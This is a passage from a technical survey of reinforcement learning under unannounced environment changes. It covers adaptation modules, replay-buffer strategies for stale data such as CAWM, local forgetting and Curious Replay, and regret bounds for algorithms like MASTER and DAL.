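That robustness may be partly due to the tasks. All five locomotion tasks change only the goal, and SeCBAD's decoder assumes a fixed variance of 1 for every prediction. If a half-cheetah's target speed jumps by 3 while its actual speed stays the same, the reward drops by 3. This gives a new regime a log-likelihood advantage of up to 4.5, enough to overcome odds of 79 to 1 against it in one step. If a weak motor shifts one reading by 0.4, the advantage is only 0.08 per step, and the agent would need about 55 steps to overcome the same odds. Rescaling the readings would help, but the current method is much better suited to large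 changes in reward than to small faults.

SeCBAD did face another kind of change in a simulated video call, where the network's capacity and delay shifted and the agent had to choose how much data to send. Over three runs, it scored close to an agent that could see the true network conditions. During training, however, SeCBAD infers the run length only from the simulator's measurements of the hidden context. A robot without such a simulator would have to train on its own transitions. The baseline that Chen and colleagues call FANS-RL is a simplified per-step version of VariBAD that lacks the separate factors and the masks, so their comparison is weak evidence about Feng and colleagues' full method.

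### Sequence models and stale history

A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, can take an agent's whole recent history as input and summarise it in its internal layers. In-context reinforcement learning, which Run and Ding survey, keeps the model's weights fixed after training, so the agent adapts only through this input, called the context. One way to train such a model is algorithm distillation, in which the designer records a reinforcement learning algorithm as it improves on many tasks, then trains the model to predict the next action in those records. On a new task, the model can improve in the same way by using a growing record of its own attempts as context.

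In a fixed environment, the ideal calculation is a belief about the hidden task $\xi$ that uses every transition in the context $C$:

$$b(\xi) \propto p(\xi)\prod_{(o,a,r,o')\in C} p_\xi(o', r \mid o, a).$$

Here $o$ is the observation before the action and $o'$ is the one after it. Every transition counts equally, however old it is. This is the belief update with the switching probability set to zero, which made the walker take another thousand steps to revise its belief.

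A longer history can therefore make the agent perform worse. Suppose the context holds 500 steps, 400 with healthy motors and the latest 100 with motors at half strength. The average response of the knee is 0.72 units, which matches motors at 90% of full strength. With a 50-step window, the agent would see only data from the weakened motors and estimate their strength correctly. Rapid Motor Adaptation discards old data in this way because its adaptation module receives only the last half second of history.

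Forgetting everything old is not a general solution either. Run and Ding call a piece of history valid, whatever its age, if the agent decides better with it than without it. Records of the healthy gait, for example, become valid again after a repair. Some of the agents they describe keep copying actions that earned high rewards before the change, or respond to new rewards only after a long delay. Others discard old evidence and recover slowly when an earlier regime returns.

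Much of this comes from training. If every training history comes from one regime, old evidence is always as good as new evidence, and the model has no reason to learn that old evidence can become outdated. Run and Ding argue that some training histories should contain both sides of a change, arranged so that the correct action is neither the most common one in the history nor the one from the most successful old episode. A large and varied collection of tasks doesn't guarantee this, because each history may still come from a single regime.

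One proposed definition of recovery time, after a change at step $\tau$, is the smallest $k$ for which the agent's average return over the $w$ steps starting at $\tau + k$ reaches a fraction $\alpha$ of the best policy's average return in the new regime. To find out why an agent recovers slowly, an experimenter can run the same model with its full history, with only recent history, and with the history cut exactly at the true change. If the last version recovers much faster than the first, the problem is data from before the change. If all three are slow, the model probably can't identify the new regime even when it sees only data from after the change.

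### Outside the training range

Frozen networks raise no false alarms, and they can't suffer catastrophic forgetting because their weights don't change. But they depend on the designer having anticipated the regimes they will encounter.

Kumar and colleagues trained with a wider spread of some conditions than others, and tested slightly beyond each range:

| Condition | Training | Simulated test |
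|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0 to 6 kg | 0 to 7 kg |
| Friction coefficient | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 |

About two fifths of the tested range of motor strength lies outside the training range, nearly all of it on the strong side. The weakest motor in the test had lost only 12% of its strength. We therefore can't infer from the 73.5% success rate how the robot would handle the faults that other researchers study. Yang, for instance, halved the walker's motor strength, five times the largest loss in the A1's training, and relied on further learning to recover.

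The real robot handled conditions further outside its training. It succeeded in most trials while carrying 12 kg, which equals its own weight and is twice the largest payload it had trained with. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot began to sag at 8 kg. Without the adaptation module, the same policy rarely fell but stopped moving forward above 8 kg. The full system also walked over a foam mattress, sand and mud without a failure, stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials, and descended the stairs of a hiking trail in 70%, although its simulator contained no stairs or soft ground. Each indoor figure comes from five trials.

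This probably works because the vector describes how the gait should change, not what caused the change. Soft ground might resist the legs much as a heavier load does, in which case the module can produce a useful output for a situation it has not encountered. This works only when the new situation resembles some mixture of the old ones. The robot still fell after sudden drops on stairs or when rocks caught several legs at once, and Kumar and colleagues suggest adding vision to address this.

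When a new environment doesn't resemble those seen in training, a library can do better than a single policy. MBCD outperformed meta-learning methods on unfamiliar mazes, and LLIRL's retrieved policies earned more reward than policies pretrained with randomisation or a recurrent network.

Widening the training range may take little extra time with a fast simulator, but it doesn't remove the limit, because someone still has to think of the fault and be able to simulate it. It also makes the adaptation module's task harder, since the module has to distinguish more possibilities from half a second of motion. And because the weights are frozen, the robot doesn't get better at oily floors by walking on more of them, whereas an agent with a library continues to train the policy for each regime it revisits.

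Rapid Motor Adaptation also has no way to detect that it has left its training range. Its adaptation module outputs eight numbers for any input, and the policy acts on them. LILAC and SeCBAD have a decoder, so they could in principle compare its predictions with what happens. A large error that persists under every vector and every run length would mean that no regime the agent can represent fits the data. The agent could then start learning again. This would reintroduce a change alarm, but only for new regimes.

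## Which old experience should the agent keep after a change?

An agent that starts learning again after a change has to decide which data to learn from. Training on random samples from a replay buffer lets the agent use each transition in many updates and keeps the network from forgetting everything except the latest data. But after a change, some stored transitions no longer match the environment.

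### Stale data and missing data

Suppose the walker's buffer holds 150,000 transitions, about as many as in Yang's experiments, when its motors drop to half strength. After another 10,000 steps, only one transition in 16 comes from the weakened robot. In the invented knee example, the response falls from 0.8 units to 0.4, but a model that fits one prediction to the whole buffer will predict 0.775. A policy that trains inside that model will learn a gait for an almost healthy robot.

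Deleting the old data can be just as harmful. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) demonstrated both problems in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, using a simulated two-jointed arm that could reach for either of two targets. One target gave a reward of 4 and the other 2, and the arm could not leave the area around the richer target once it had entered. Then the richer target's reward fell to 1. After that, the arm began every training episode inside that area, so it could observe the new reward but nothing else. An agent with a good model should work out that it is now better to head for the other target from anywhere outside that area.

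Wan and colleagues tested two agents that learn world models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, and neither adapted. When DreamerV2 kept its whole replay buffer, it continued to overestimate the reduced reward. When the experimenters cleared the buffer at the change and refilled it with 50 random episodes, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly but lost its reward predictions for the rest of the space, because it no longer had any data from there to train on.

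In this task, only the records near one target were wrong. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes deleting old data only where new data arrive. The agent first learns a distance between states, which is small if the agent can get from one to the other in few steps. When a new transition arrives and the buffer already holds its limit of transitions from nearby states, the agent deletes the oldest of those.

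With this buffer, both DreamerV2 and PlaNet came close to the best possible return after the change. DreamerV2 estimated the reduced reward at about 1, compared with about 2.5 using a large ordinary buffer. In a simpler task with an underpowered car, the agent needed only about 30,000 stored transitions, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed.

A weak motor is harder to handle this way because it makes the records from nearly every posture wrong. The agent would replace them only as the robot revisited each posture, and a stumbling robot may not return to the postures of a good stride for a long time. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward. They point out that new dynamics can also change the distances between states, so the agent would have to keep relearning which states are neighbours.

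### Discarding the data but keeping the model

For changes that affect the dynamics everywhere, Yang proposes Changepoint-Aware World Models (CAWM), which discards nearly all the old data but keeps the trained networks. The agent is DreamerV3, whose world model predicts its next compressed state, then recomputes it once the observation arrives. The dynamics loss measures the gap between the two results, so it rises when the physics changes.

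This loss also moves as the agent learns, and a detector with a fixed baseline would mistake some of that movement for a change. CAWM therefore uses a baseline that slides along with training. The agent records the loss every 100 frames, subtracts the mean of a trailing window of 100 earlier values, and divides by their standard deviation. It then feeds the result, $z_t$, to CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

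and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds 8. If a change lifts the loss by 4.5 standard deviations, $S_t$ gains 4 per reading and passes 8 at the third reading, 300 frames after the change. A rise of 1.5 standard deviations takes nine readings.

If the loss rises by less than about 0.9 standard deviations per 10,000 frames, the baseline rises with it and the detector never accumulates evidence of a change. The detector therefore ignores ordinary learning, but it would also miss slow wear, as would Domberg and Schildbach's rolling mean. It has only about 10,000 frames to catch an abrupt change, because after that the baseline contains only readings from the new regime and the higher loss looks normal.

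After an alarm, the agent caps the buffer at 10,000 transitions and drops the oldest first. Nearly all the remaining transitions still come from the old regime at that point, but new ones replace half of them after 5,000 steps and all of them after 10,000. The agent keeps its policy and its encoder, the network that turns sensor readings into a compressed state, because new physics does not change how readings relate to states.

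Yang compared CAWM with two other agents. The passive agent kept training on all its experience. The other restarted the parts of its world model that predict dynamics and rewards, much as MBCD starts a new model for a new regime, but kept its encoder and policy. The table gives the average return over three runs.

| Change | Frames after the change | Passive | Restarted model | CAWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
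| Gravity doubled | 0 to 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 0 to 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

CAWM recovered faster than the restarted agent, whose return crashed a second time while it relearned the physics from scratch. With motor strength halved, CAWM later led the restarted agent by 56, 23 and 2 points in the three runs, which Yang treats as a tie. Neither agent regained the walker's earlier return of about 900, though that may be impossible for a robot that can't deliver large forces.

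It is unclear whether the restarted agent kept its old data. Yang writes that the restart replaces the step that discards data, which suggests the agent kept them, but also that the two responses differ only in whether the agent discards its learned dynamics, which suggests it did not. If it did keep them, its recovery to 440 means that stale data are not the only reason the passive agent stayed at 173. The old network may also have become hard to retrain.

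In all of these runs, the experimenter triggered the response at the known moment of change. The detector triggered it only in three further runs with doubled gravity. It raised no alarm before the change, and CAWM beat the passive agent by 203 points in the later window, the same margin as with known timing.

Forgetting also hurt performance when the change was mild. With gravity 1.5 times normal, the passive agent recovered to about 900, while the agent that discarded its data levelled off at about 716. CAWM applies the same cap after every alarm, however large the change. Yang suggests scaling the amount of forgetting to the strength of the evidence instead.

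### How much weight old data deserve

In a companion study, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain this difference with a simple formula. Suppose the agent wants to estimate one number, such as how much a certain command speeds up the knee. It has $n_o$ old readings and $n_f$ fresh ones, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the change has moved the true value by $M$. Averaging cuts the noise variance to $s_o = \sigma^2/n_o$ for the old readings and $s_f = \sigma^2/n_f$ for the fresh ones. If the agent gives the old average a weight of $\beta$ and the fresh average the rest, its mean squared error is

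$$(1-\beta)^2 s_f + \beta^2 s_o + \beta^2 M^2.$$

The term with $M^2$ is the bias from using outdated readings. The other two terms come from noise, which shrinks as the number of readings grows. The weight that minimises the total error is

$$\beta^\star = \frac{s_f}{M^2 + s_o + s_f}.$$

In the knee example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.04. Suppose the agent has 400 old readings and 4 fresh ones, so $s_o$ is 0.0001 and $s_f$ is 0.01. If the motors are 10% weaker, the response drops from 0.8 to 0.72, so $M$ is 0.08 and the best weight on the old data is 0.01 / (0.0064 + 0.0001 + 0.01), or 61%. If the motors are at half strength, $M$ is 0.4 and the best weight is 0.01 / (0.16 + 0.0001 + 0.01), or 6%. The next table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) for three ways of using the data.

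| What the agent uses | Motors 10% weaker | Motors 50% weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Best weighting of old and fresh readings | 0.063 | 0.097 |
| Fresh readings only | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| All 404 readings, counted equally | 0.080 | 0.396 |

After the small change, the agent does better by ignoring the change than by deleting its old data. After the large change, deleting the old data is almost as good as the best possible weighting, and keeping it makes the error four times as large.

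A replay buffer usually has no such weights, so the practical choice is between all $N$ stored transitions and the newest $w$. If a fraction $\rho$ of the full buffer is stale and a fraction $\rho_w$ of the window is, then switching to the window reduces the error by

$$M^2(\rho^2 - \rho_w^2) - \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{w} - \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right).$$

A window of the 4 fresh readings helps as much as it hurts when $M$ is about 0.10, which corresponds to motors 12.5% weaker. The formula also covers regimes that return. If the motors have just been repaired after a long spell of weakness, the newest data are the most misleading, so $\rho_w$ is larger than $\rho$ and both terms count against the window.

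A neural network needs far more data to learn a whole gait than to estimate the single average that the formula describes. The network's break-even point should therefore be at a larger change than 12.5%, as it was in the experiments.

### Permanent, recurring and absent changes

Yang and colleagues again used the walker and DreamerV3. One agent trained on its full history and another on only its newest 10,000 transitions, about 20 episodes. Both branched from the same trained agent, with five pairs of runs. After 40,000 frames, the experimenters permanently halved the motor strength, permanently disabled one motor, alternated between full and half strength every 20,000 frames, or changed nothing. The table gives the average return over the following 90,000 frames.

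| Change | Age-staleness score | Full history | Newest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors halved for good | 1.00 | 177 | 323 |
| One motor disabled for good | 1.00 | 232 | 404 |
| Full and half strength alternate | 0.54 | 481 | 290 |
| No change | undefined | 936 | 735 |

The score in the second column measures how well a transition's age predicts whether it is out of date. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stale transition is older than a randomly chosen valid one, counting ties as half. After a single permanent change, every stale transition is older than every valid one, so the score is 1. If the buffer holds equal blocks of healthy, weak and healthy data, in that order, and the motors are currently healthy, the weak data are stale. They are newer than half the valid data and older than the other half, so the score is 0.5 and age predicts staleness no better than chance.

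Forgetting therefore helped when the change lasted and hurt when it did not, although the motors weakened by the same amount in both cases. Agents that forgot lost about as many points when the motor strength alternated (191) as when nothing changed (201). Yang and colleagues then varied how often the original strength returned. As the returns became more frequent, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.53, and the effect of forgetting went from a gain of 146 points to a loss of 287. At a score of 0.87, the measured loss was 19 points, but the true effect could have been a gain. The frequency of returns also determines how long the agent trains at each strength, so the score may not account for the whole effect.

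Whether forgetting old experience helped depended on the size of the change, as the formula predicts. Forgetting hurt performance when the motors lost 10%, 30% or 40% of their strength and helped when they lost 50%. At a loss of 70%, every method did too badly for a useful comparison.

In one control, an agent that kept 10,000 transitions drawn evenly from its whole history earned 128 after the permanent change, against 220 for the passive agent, so the benefit of a small window comes from keeping recent data, not from keeping less data. In a second control, an agent cleared its buffer once, at the known moment of change, and then let it grow again. It earned 425, compared with 288 for a permanent 10,000-transition window in the same runs. When the regimes alternated, however, one-time clearing earned 175 points less than the passive agent.

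Forgetting hurt more consistently across settings than it helped. On the half-cheetah, forgetting gained 184 points after permanent damage and lost 126 when conditions alternated. With TD-MPC2, a different world-model algorithm, forgetting lost 123 points when conditions alternated and gained only 8 after damage, a difference that could be due to chance. TD-MPC2 still earned close to 800 points after the damage with its full history, so there was little left to gain. When joint damping rose and fell in a cycle, forgetting lost 222 points.

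### Choosing from the robot's own motor responses

In these experiments, the simulator labels each transition as stale or valid. A real robot has no such labels, so Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct them from how the joints respond to commands. For each episode and joint, they calculate

$$K = \frac{\sum_t (v_{t+1} - v_t)\,a_t}{\sum_t a_t^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $a_t$ is the command, $v_t$ is the joint's speed and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $K$ is the average change in speed per unit of command. If a motor lost half its strength and nothing else changed, $K$ would halve.

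A standard algorithm then divides the record of $K$ values into segments in which $K$ is roughly constant. The selector labels an earlier segment as stale if it differs clearly from the last one, and uses these labels to estimate the age-staleness score. It also estimates the size of the change as one minus the ratio of the median $K$ in fresh data to the median $K$ in stale data. If the score is at least 0.87 and the size is at least 0.40, it recommends the newest 10,000 transitions. Otherwise, it recommends the full history.

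The size estimates were reasonable, at 0.43 for a true strength loss of 0.5 and 0.35 for a loss of 0.4. The algorithm located the permanent halving within three episodes in all five runs. But the selector chose to forget in only three of them, although forgetting was better in all five. In one of the failures, both estimates fell short of their thresholds. In the other, the size estimate passed its threshold, but the estimated score was 0.47 when it should have been 1.

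The selector picked the better option in 19 of the 24 saved histories, but a rule that never discards data might have done as well. That rule would have failed in the five runs with halved motors, and it would have scored 19 if keeping the data was better in every other run. The averages for the other conditions mostly favour keeping. Some of the selector's correct decisions were also partly luck, since it missed some of the alternations and kept the data only because it underestimated the size of the change. $K$ can drift when nothing has changed, because it also depends on the gait and on contact with the ground. The thresholds and the test histories both come from the walker.

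The selector works only in retrospect because it divides up a finished record, and what counts as "stale" depends on the last segment of that record. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the algorithm with an online detector that uses only past data. Even then, no detector can tell a permanent change from an alternating one during the first 20,000 frames after the motors weaken, because both produce the same kind of data and both have an age-staleness score of 1. The agent needs a forecast of whether the old regime will return, either from earlier experience of returns or from a designer who knows, for example, that the robot goes in for repairs.

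### Changing the mixture instead of deleting

An agent that can't forecast may do better to keep its old data but train on them less often. In Curious Replay, introduced by Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, the chance of replaying transition $i$ is proportional to its priority,

$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + (|\mathcal{L}_i| + \epsilon)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $v_i$ counts how often the agent has already trained on the transition, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the world model's loss on it. With Kauvar and colleagues' values ($c = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.7$), the first term is 10,000 when the count is 0, about 280 when it is 10, and 8 when it is 20. The agent therefore trains heavily on new transitions at first, and later replays them mainly if the model predicts them badly.

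Kauvar and colleagues tested this on control tasks in which they limited the movement of some joints, then lifted the limits after 500,000 steps. Halfway through the remaining training, the average return over three tasks was 508 with Curious Replay and 121 with uniform replay. In another test, a ball appeared in an empty arena while an agent explored it without outside reward. The agent with Curious Replay bumped into the ball five times within about 50,000 steps, and the ordinary agent took more than six times as long to do the same.

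Clearing the buffer when the ball appeared also sped up the ordinary agent, although in only two runs. But when the experimenters later removed the ball and cleared the buffer, the model's predictions about the ball became much worse. The agent with Curious Replay did not forget in this way. However, Curious Replay lowers returns on some unchanging tasks with rare rewards. On one, swinging up a pole on a cart, it cut DreamerV3's return from 793 to 346, though the average over 20 tasks barely changed.

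These changes mostly added new possibilities and left much of the old data correct. Halving motor strength, by contrast, makes nearly every old record contradict the new ones. The loss term could then favour outdated data, because a model that has learned the new physics predicts the old transitions badly, which raises their priority. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for agents that prioritise transitions by their temporal-difference errors.

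Duan and colleagues' method, DEER, looks for a change in the sequence of rewards and then compares the value of each old state and action before and after it. Transitions whose value has hardly changed keep a high priority for replay. The researchers tested DEER on a simulated half-cheetah by altering the friction and joint damping. After the most extreme alteration, DEER scored 9,856 over the next 100,000 steps, and the best of four other replay methods scored 8,044. After an alteration a quarter as large, DEER scored 11,790 and the best of the others 11,024. With no alteration, all five methods scored about the same.

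Another approach guarantees both old and recent data a share of training. *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Luke Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo, 2024) splits DreamerV3's buffer into two equal halves, one holding the newest data and the other a uniform random sample of everything the agent has seen. To keep the sample uniform, the agent gives each stretch of 512 steps a random number and keeps the stretches with the highest numbers. By the end of four Atari games, the first game still supplied one eighth of the training data.

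Their agent, WMAR, lost 0.07 of its score on earlier games, on a scale where 1 is the score of an agent trained on that game alone. An agent with an ordinary buffer of the same total size lost 0.67, but it learned new games faster than WMAR. In *ARROW*, Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) extended the design to six games and found the same tradeoff. They also tried giving a quarter or three quarters of the buffer to the long-term sample. More long-term data tended to mean less forgetting and slower learning, but the differences were about as large as the variation between runs.

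Atari games look so different that one network can learn them all without contradiction. The walker is a harder test because the same posture and command lead to different results in different regimes. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris found that after the motors permanently lost half their strength, an agent with a mixed buffer modelled on WMAR earned 387, compared with 177 for one that kept the full history and 323 for one that kept only the newest 10,000 transitions. When the regimes alternated, the agent with the mixed buffer earned 484, level with the full history. It did worse only when nothing changed, earning 816 against 936. Of the options in the study, the mixed buffer is the best compromise for an agent that can't tell whether a change will last.

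### Why returning regimes favour a library

A compromise still means training one model and one policy on conflicting data. *Same State, Different Task (2021)* reports this problem for tasks with the same states and actions but different goals. A single policy with a shared replay buffer learned mediocre behaviour in both tasks, even though it had all the relevant data. OWL, an agent that keeps a separate part of its policy for each task, avoided the conflict and did almost as well when it had to work out the current task as when it was told.

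The walker's results leave room for a similar gain. Under alternation, the agent that kept all its experience earned 481. An agent that never faced a change earned 936, and one that cleared its buffer once after a permanent halving earned 425. A rough estimate from these separate experiments is that an agent with a trained policy for each regime, switching immediately at each change, would average about 650 on the same schedule. This suggests that the agent with the full history lost a good deal of reward by treating the two regimes as one.

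A library avoids most of this dilemma by storing each regime's data separately. MBCD, for example, keeps one buffer per regime, so the agent never has to decide whether to delete the healthy data. Storage is rarely a problem for a robot that senses only its joints. At about 30 numbers per transition, 150,000 of the walker's transitions take up under 20 megabytes, whereas the same number of small colour images would need nearly 2 gigabytes. The extra networks and mistakes in sorting the data are bigger problems. If the agent assigns weak-motor data to the healthy regime, it adds stale data to the healthy buffer.

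The CAWM results also suggest a different way for a library to add a regime. MBCD copies the policy but trains a new environment model from scratch, and the agent that restarted its model had a second crash as a result. A library could instead copy the existing model too, pair the copy with an empty buffer, and keep the original unchanged in case its regime returns. Yang did not test this, and lists a comparison with an explicit bank of models as future work.

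## What can be proved about learning under unannounced change?

Yang's experiments measure how a few agents performed under a few faults. A proof can bound how much reward an agent loses in every environment of a given kind, including ones nobody has simulated. Theorists usually measure this loss as dynamic regret, the difference between the reward from always following the best policy for the current regime and the reward the agent earns.

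Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, divide the agent's experience into $T$ rounds. In an episodic task, one round is a whole episode. If $f_t(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in round $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $R_t$ is the reward the agent receives, then

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_\pi f_t(\pi) - R_t\right).$$

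If a walker with weak motors could earn a reward of 0.47 per episode but earns 0.17, its regret grows by 0.30 per episode. A useful guarantee bounds total regret by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ (here, episodes), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

### Two ways to measure change

No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in an environment that changes without limit. Suppose there are two policies, and a coin toss before every round decides which of them earns 1 and which earns 0. Any agent earns 0.5 per round on average, while the best sequence of policies earns 1, so the expected regret over $T$ rounds is $T/2$. Every useful bound therefore includes some measure of how much the environment changes.

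One measure of change is the number of regimes, $L$, which is the number of change points plus one. A good learner in a fixed environment loses roughly $\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ rounds. If $T$ rounds are split into $L$ equally long regimes and the learner starts afresh in each, it loses roughly $L\sqrt{T/L} = \sqrt{LT}$ in total.

The other measure is the total variation, $\Delta$, which is the sum over consecutive rounds of the largest change in any policy's expected reward. The hardest environments for this measure have barely detectable changes. In a block of $B$ rounds, an agent cannot reliably tell apart two policies whose rewards differ by $1/\sqrt{B}$, so it loses about $\sqrt{B}$ per block and $T/\sqrt{B}$ over $T$ rounds. Switching which policy is better in every block produces a total variation of about $T/B^{3/2}$. Setting this equal to $\Delta$ gives a regret of about $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

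Suppose a motor fault costs the worst-affected policy 0.5 of its reward during a run of 10,000 rounds. If the motor fails at once, $L$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is 0.5, so the first formula gives 141 and the second 368. If the motor weakens evenly over 1,000 rounds, $L$ is about 1,000 and the first formula gives about 3,200, while the second still gives 368 because $\Delta$ is still 0.5. Counting regimes is therefore better suited to abrupt faults, and measuring variation to slow wear. Both formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors, which matter a great deal.

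The paper that introduced *DARLING* proves the first lower bounds on regret for abrupt changes in episodic problems. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $N_T$ changes, every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAH^3N_TT}$ in some environment.

### MASTER: copies of a learner at several time scales

Before 2021, most algorithms for changing environments restarted on a fixed schedule or used a fixed window of recent data. Even if the designer knew $L$, the best regret these algorithms could guarantee was $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For the motor that fails at once, that is 585 instead of 141. Wei and Luo proposed MASTER, which wraps around a learner designed for fixed environments and does not require $L$ or $\Delta$ as input.

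Before every round, the base learner must produce an optimistic estimate $\tilde f_t$ of the best policy's reward. In a fixed environment, with high probability, this estimate must never fall below the true best value, and its average excess over the rewards received must stay below a bound $\rho(t)$, which typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. When the environment has changed slightly, the estimate may miss both conditions by up to the amount of the change. Algorithms that choose whichever action could plausibly have the highest reward usually meet these conditions.

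The agent's regret in each round has two parts, $(f_t^\star - \tilde f_t)$ and $(\tilde f_t - R_t)$, where $f_t^\star$ is the best policy's true value. The agent can compute the second part but not the first, which grows when a formerly poor policy becomes the best one. For example, if a technician repairs the walker's motors, its careful gait may earn the same reward as before. A newly started learner would try the fast gait, but a learner that stopped trying it long ago has no evidence that anything has improved.

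MASTER therefore starts new copies of the base learner at random, for periods of different lengths. It works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. At the start of a block of $2^n$ rounds, it divides the block into pieces of length $2^m$, for every $m$ from 0 to $n$, and schedules a new copy in each piece with probability $\rho(2^n)/\rho(2^m)$. If $\rho$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, a 16-round block gets one copy of length 16 and, on average, 1.4 copies of length 8, 2 of length 4, 2.8 of length 2 and 4 of length 1.

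In each round, only the shortest copy scheduled for that round acts and learns. Longer copies pause and later resume where they stopped. Short copies can reveal large changes quickly, and long ones have time to reveal small changes.

The agent also keeps $U_t$, the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began, and runs two tests:

- When a copy of length $2^m$ ends, the agent checks whether its average reward exceeded $U_t$ by at least $9\hat\rho(2^m)$. If so, the estimates are no longer optimistic.
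- After every round, the agent checks whether the average gap between estimate and reward since the start of the block is at least $3\hat\rho$ of the block's length so far. If so, the regret is larger than a fixed environment would allow.

Here $\hat\rho(t) = 6(\log_2 T + 1)\log(T/\delta)\,\rho(t)$, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. If either test detects a problem, the agent discards every copy and restarts with a block of one round.

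Wei and Luo's theorem bounds the regret by the smaller of $\sqrt{LT}$ and $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. It covers several kinds of bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses actions that don't affect any state. It also covers episodic problems that have finite sets of states and actions, or whose dynamics and rewards are linear in known features. In problems without episodes, the bound increases by about $T^{3/4}$ unless the agent knows an upper limit on how long it takes to get from any state to any other.

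### Thresholds that rewards cannot reach

The paper on MASTER contains no experiments. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, put numbers into the two tests. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference that each test measures can never exceed 1. Since $\rho(T)$ is at least $1/\sqrt{T}$, the first test can raise an alarm only if

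$$54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\log(T/\delta) \le \sqrt{T}.$$

With a million rounds, the left side is at least 15,600 and the right side is 1,000, so a copy would have to exceed the estimate by more than 15 on a scale that ends at 1. Even with $\delta$ close to 1, which gives almost no protection against failure, the inequality doesn't hold until about 1.24 billion rounds. Gerogiannis and colleagues apply this figure to both tests, but the second test's threshold is a third as high, so by the same calculation it could raise an alarm with about 80 million rounds.

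That is still out of reach for a robot. At 500 decisions per episode, 80 million episodes is 40 billion decisions, over 30 times the simulated experience in the first stage of Rapid Motor Adaptation. The constants in the regret bound cause a similar problem. An agent can lose at most 1 per round, so its total loss over $T$ rounds can't exceed $T$. The bound is larger than $T$ until $T$ reaches about $4 \times 10^{14}$, so it guarantees nothing for shorter runs.

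If its tests never raise an alarm, MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random, because only the random scheduling remains. Gerogiannis and colleagues checked this on bandits with five actions, over 100,000 rounds and 4,000 runs per setting. MASTER raised no alarm in any setting. Its regret was close to that of a bandit algorithm with a 5% chance of restarting each round, and higher than that of one whose restart rate matched the frequency of changes.

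The best-known rival in these experiments, GLR-klUCB, combines a bandit algorithm with a generalised likelihood-ratio test. For each action, the test splits the reward history at every possible point and checks whether the averages before and after differ by more than chance would explain. When the average rewards changed ten times at even intervals, by 0.1 to 0.4 each time, GLR-klUCB flagged 8.3 changes per run. In a harder version, where the worst action became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05, it flagged only 1.2.

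These runs were far too short for MASTER's tests to work, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how MASTER would perform over billions of rounds. A designer could lower the thresholds by hand, but the proof relies on the original thresholds to prevent false alarms.

The proof also has a gap, which the same researchers describe in the *DARLING* paper. One step must show that a short copy will soon start once the agent is losing reward, and it treats each scheduling decision as an independent coin toss. But the calculation counts only rounds before the block ends, and earlier tosses affect when the block ends, because a copy they started may have triggered a restart. The counted tosses are therefore neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. The researchers doubt there is an easy fix.

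MASTER's bound may still be true despite the error in its proof. For bandits, specialised algorithms from 2019 had already reached $\sqrt{LT}$ without knowing $L$, but for problems with states, MASTER's bound now lacks a valid published proof. One group of researchers criticised the thresholds, found the error and produced the main successors, although anyone can check the threshold calculation in a few lines.

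### Detectors in place of regret tests

That group instead runs a change detector on raw rewards and transitions. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DAL, a bandit method that extends the modular design of *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025). DAL combines any bandit learner for fixed environments with a detector and a schedule of forced exploration. The designer picks a small set of probe actions so that any change worth detecting alters the average reward of at least one of them. The agent plays each probe once, lets the learner act for a long stretch, and repeats. If the detector finds a change in any probe's reward history, DAL restarts the learner and clears the histories.

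If the base learner's regret over $n$ rounds is at most $R(n)$, the theorem for DAL bounds the total by roughly

$$(N_T+1)\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{N_T+1}\right) + \sqrt{N_e\,(N_T+1)\,T},$$

where $N_e$ is the number of probes. The first term is the cost of learning each regime from scratch, and the second is the cost of probing. For many kinds of bandit this gives $\sqrt{N_TT}$, the same dependence on the number of changes as in MASTER's bound.

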